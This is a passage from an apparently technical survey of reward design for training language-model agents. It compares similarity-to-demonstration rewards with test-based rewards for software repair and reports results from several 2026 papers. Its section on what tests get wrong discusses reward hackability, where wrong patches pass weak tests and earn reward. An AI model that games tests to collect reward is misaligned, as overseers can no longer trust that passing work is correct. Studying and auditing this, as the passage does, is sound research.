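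SCPO lacks the shaping guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that a bonus given only once can still change which attempt training favors. A step that resembles the reference can also do harm in its new context, as the SCPO paper acknowledges. Its preliminary tests on mathematics and code showed no clear improvement, probably because the similarity model couldn't distinguish a correct step from a subtly wrong one. The method also does nothing when every attempt fails. An expert demonstration could serve as the reference in those cases, but the paper suggests storing the model's own past successes for this purpose instead.

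### Demonstrations first, results afterwards

Another approach is to train with demonstrations until the model sometimes succeeds, then continue with the outcome reward alone. Deng and colleagues got their best results by training with SRL first and then with outcome rewards. *RMSWeb* makes a similar switch within training, teaching the expert's action only in groups where no attempt is good enough.

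Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *EXECCRITIC* that reinforcement learning worked better after SFT on demonstrations. They trained a model to write software tests that detect a reported bug. At first, 22.2% of its tests failed on the broken code and passed on the repaired code, as they should. SFT on 5,000 demonstrations raised this to 39.6%, and doubling the number of demonstrations brought no further gain. Reinforcement learning from the 5,000-demonstration checkpoint then raised it to 62.2%. When reinforcement learning began without SFT, the reward stayed low and unsteady, presumably because too many groups contained only failures.

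The choice of demonstrations affected reinforcement learning much more than SFT. With demonstrations from GPT-5.6-sol that left out its reasoning, the model scored 35.4% after SFT but only 36.2% after reinforcement learning. The 62.2% came from demonstrations by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker test writer, that included its reasoning. Since both the teacher and the inclusion of reasoning changed, the experiment can't show which was responsible.

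Switching to the outcome reward removes the pressure to resemble the expert, but it doesn't undo the earlier effects of that pressure. If the first stage lowers the probability of pressing Enter to 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain an attempt that presses it, and the outcome reward can't reinforce an action the model never takes. A KL penalty towards the first-stage model would make this narrowing last longer. So it is probably better to keep the first stage short and end it once most groups contain some successes.

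### Training software agents on tests

When a program can check the result, researchers can leave similarity out of the reward. SWE-RL did not run code during training, but several newer systems for repairing software do.

*BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with SFT on patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only the roughly 35% that passed all tests. It then ran the new model's own patches through the tests, trained a reward model to predict the results, and used those predictions as the reward. A second model assigned more of the credit to the edited lines that seemed to matter. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 17.8% to 23.4% with SFT, to 38.3% with the predicted rewards, and to 40.7% with line-level credit added. GRPO after the same SFT reached 36.1%.

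The reward model takes only the patch as input, which worked better than also giving it the bug report (40.7% against 39.4%). Without the report, it can't assess whether a patch fixes the reported problem, so it has to score patches by what passing ones tend to look like. It ranked the better of two patches higher 82.4% of the time. Its training labels came from tests, but it is still a proxy. The paper also compares its 40.7% with SWE-RL's 41.0%, but the models and test procedures differed too much for the comparison to show whether tests make a better reward than similarity.

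Tao and colleagues used tests more directly. Their repair agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes a patch, sees the result of a test and can revise the patch up to five times. In training, a patch that passes all the official tests earns a reward of 1.5 if it is the agent's first and 1.0 if it is a revision. Valid patches that fall short earn at most 0.2, and resemblance to the developers' patch adds nothing to the reward.

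The finished agent can't use the official tests when it works on a new bug, so a separate agent writes a test from the bug report. If a single agent wrote both the patch and the test, it could make the same mistake in each, such as forgetting that a list may be empty. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent (%) | Trained repair agent (%) |
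|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained test writer | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained test writer | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Official test | 69.4 | 77.6 |

Training on test results raised the score by 7.1 points even when the agent had no test to consult. Adding the trained test writer brought the total gain to 11.4 points, although writing tests and revising patches takes extra computation. Tests from the untrained writer made both repair agents worse, because the agents revised their patches to satisfy wrong requirements.

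Training still uses the developers' patch, but to evaluate generated tests. A test earns a positive reward only if it fails on the broken code and passes once the patch is applied. It earns more if it also distinguishes correct from incorrect patches by other models. The demonstration thus helps to build a check of behaviour, which a repair can pass even if its code is completely different from the developers'.

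### What tests get wrong

Tests can accept wrong patches. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) judged 324 of 5,016 rewarded attempts (about 6.5%) in one training set to be wrong fixes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises an earlier study, which found that 7.8% of the passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect.

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. The share is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, since faulty tests can make models fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a test that requires the developers' exact wording of a message, even though the task description never mentions it. If such tests reject every reasonable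 patch, the group provides no training signal. If they reject only some, training favours the patches that match the developers' choices. Such a test is partly a similarity reward, and it penalises valid alternatives as an exact-match reward does.

Stricter tests catch more faulty solutions but can also reject correct ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and examined 100 patches that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47% contained faulty logic and 35% were incomplete fixes. But for 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests required details specific to the reference patch. Tests are still a better basis for reward than text overlap, because a person can find and correct a faulty requirement, whereas overlap penalises every difference in wording by design.

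### When nothing can check the result

Weighted sums, shaping, SCPO and a second stage of outcome rewards all need a measure of success. When none is available, Masud and colleagues recommend using the proxy closest to the task, such as a ranking score for search results or a learned judge for matters of taste. They warn against treating a high similarity score as evidence that the output is correct.

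Similarity can then be the main reward, but the designer has to make it track correctness as closely as possible. For an agent's actions, this favours verified demonstrations and a matcher that gives full marks only to equivalent actions. It also favours a competence check for groups in which no action comes close to the demonstration, and a KL penalty to limit drift. For open-ended text, no matcher can recognise every good answer, so a short period of similarity training is safer than a long one.

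Tasks described as having "no check" often just lack one that is practical to run on every attempt. People may still be able to judge a few hundred attempts. Masud and colleagues advise measuring how well the proxy's ranking agrees with such judgements and watching for the point in training where the reward keeps rising but accuracy doesn't. The judged attempts should come from the current model, because accuracy on stored examples is a poor guide.
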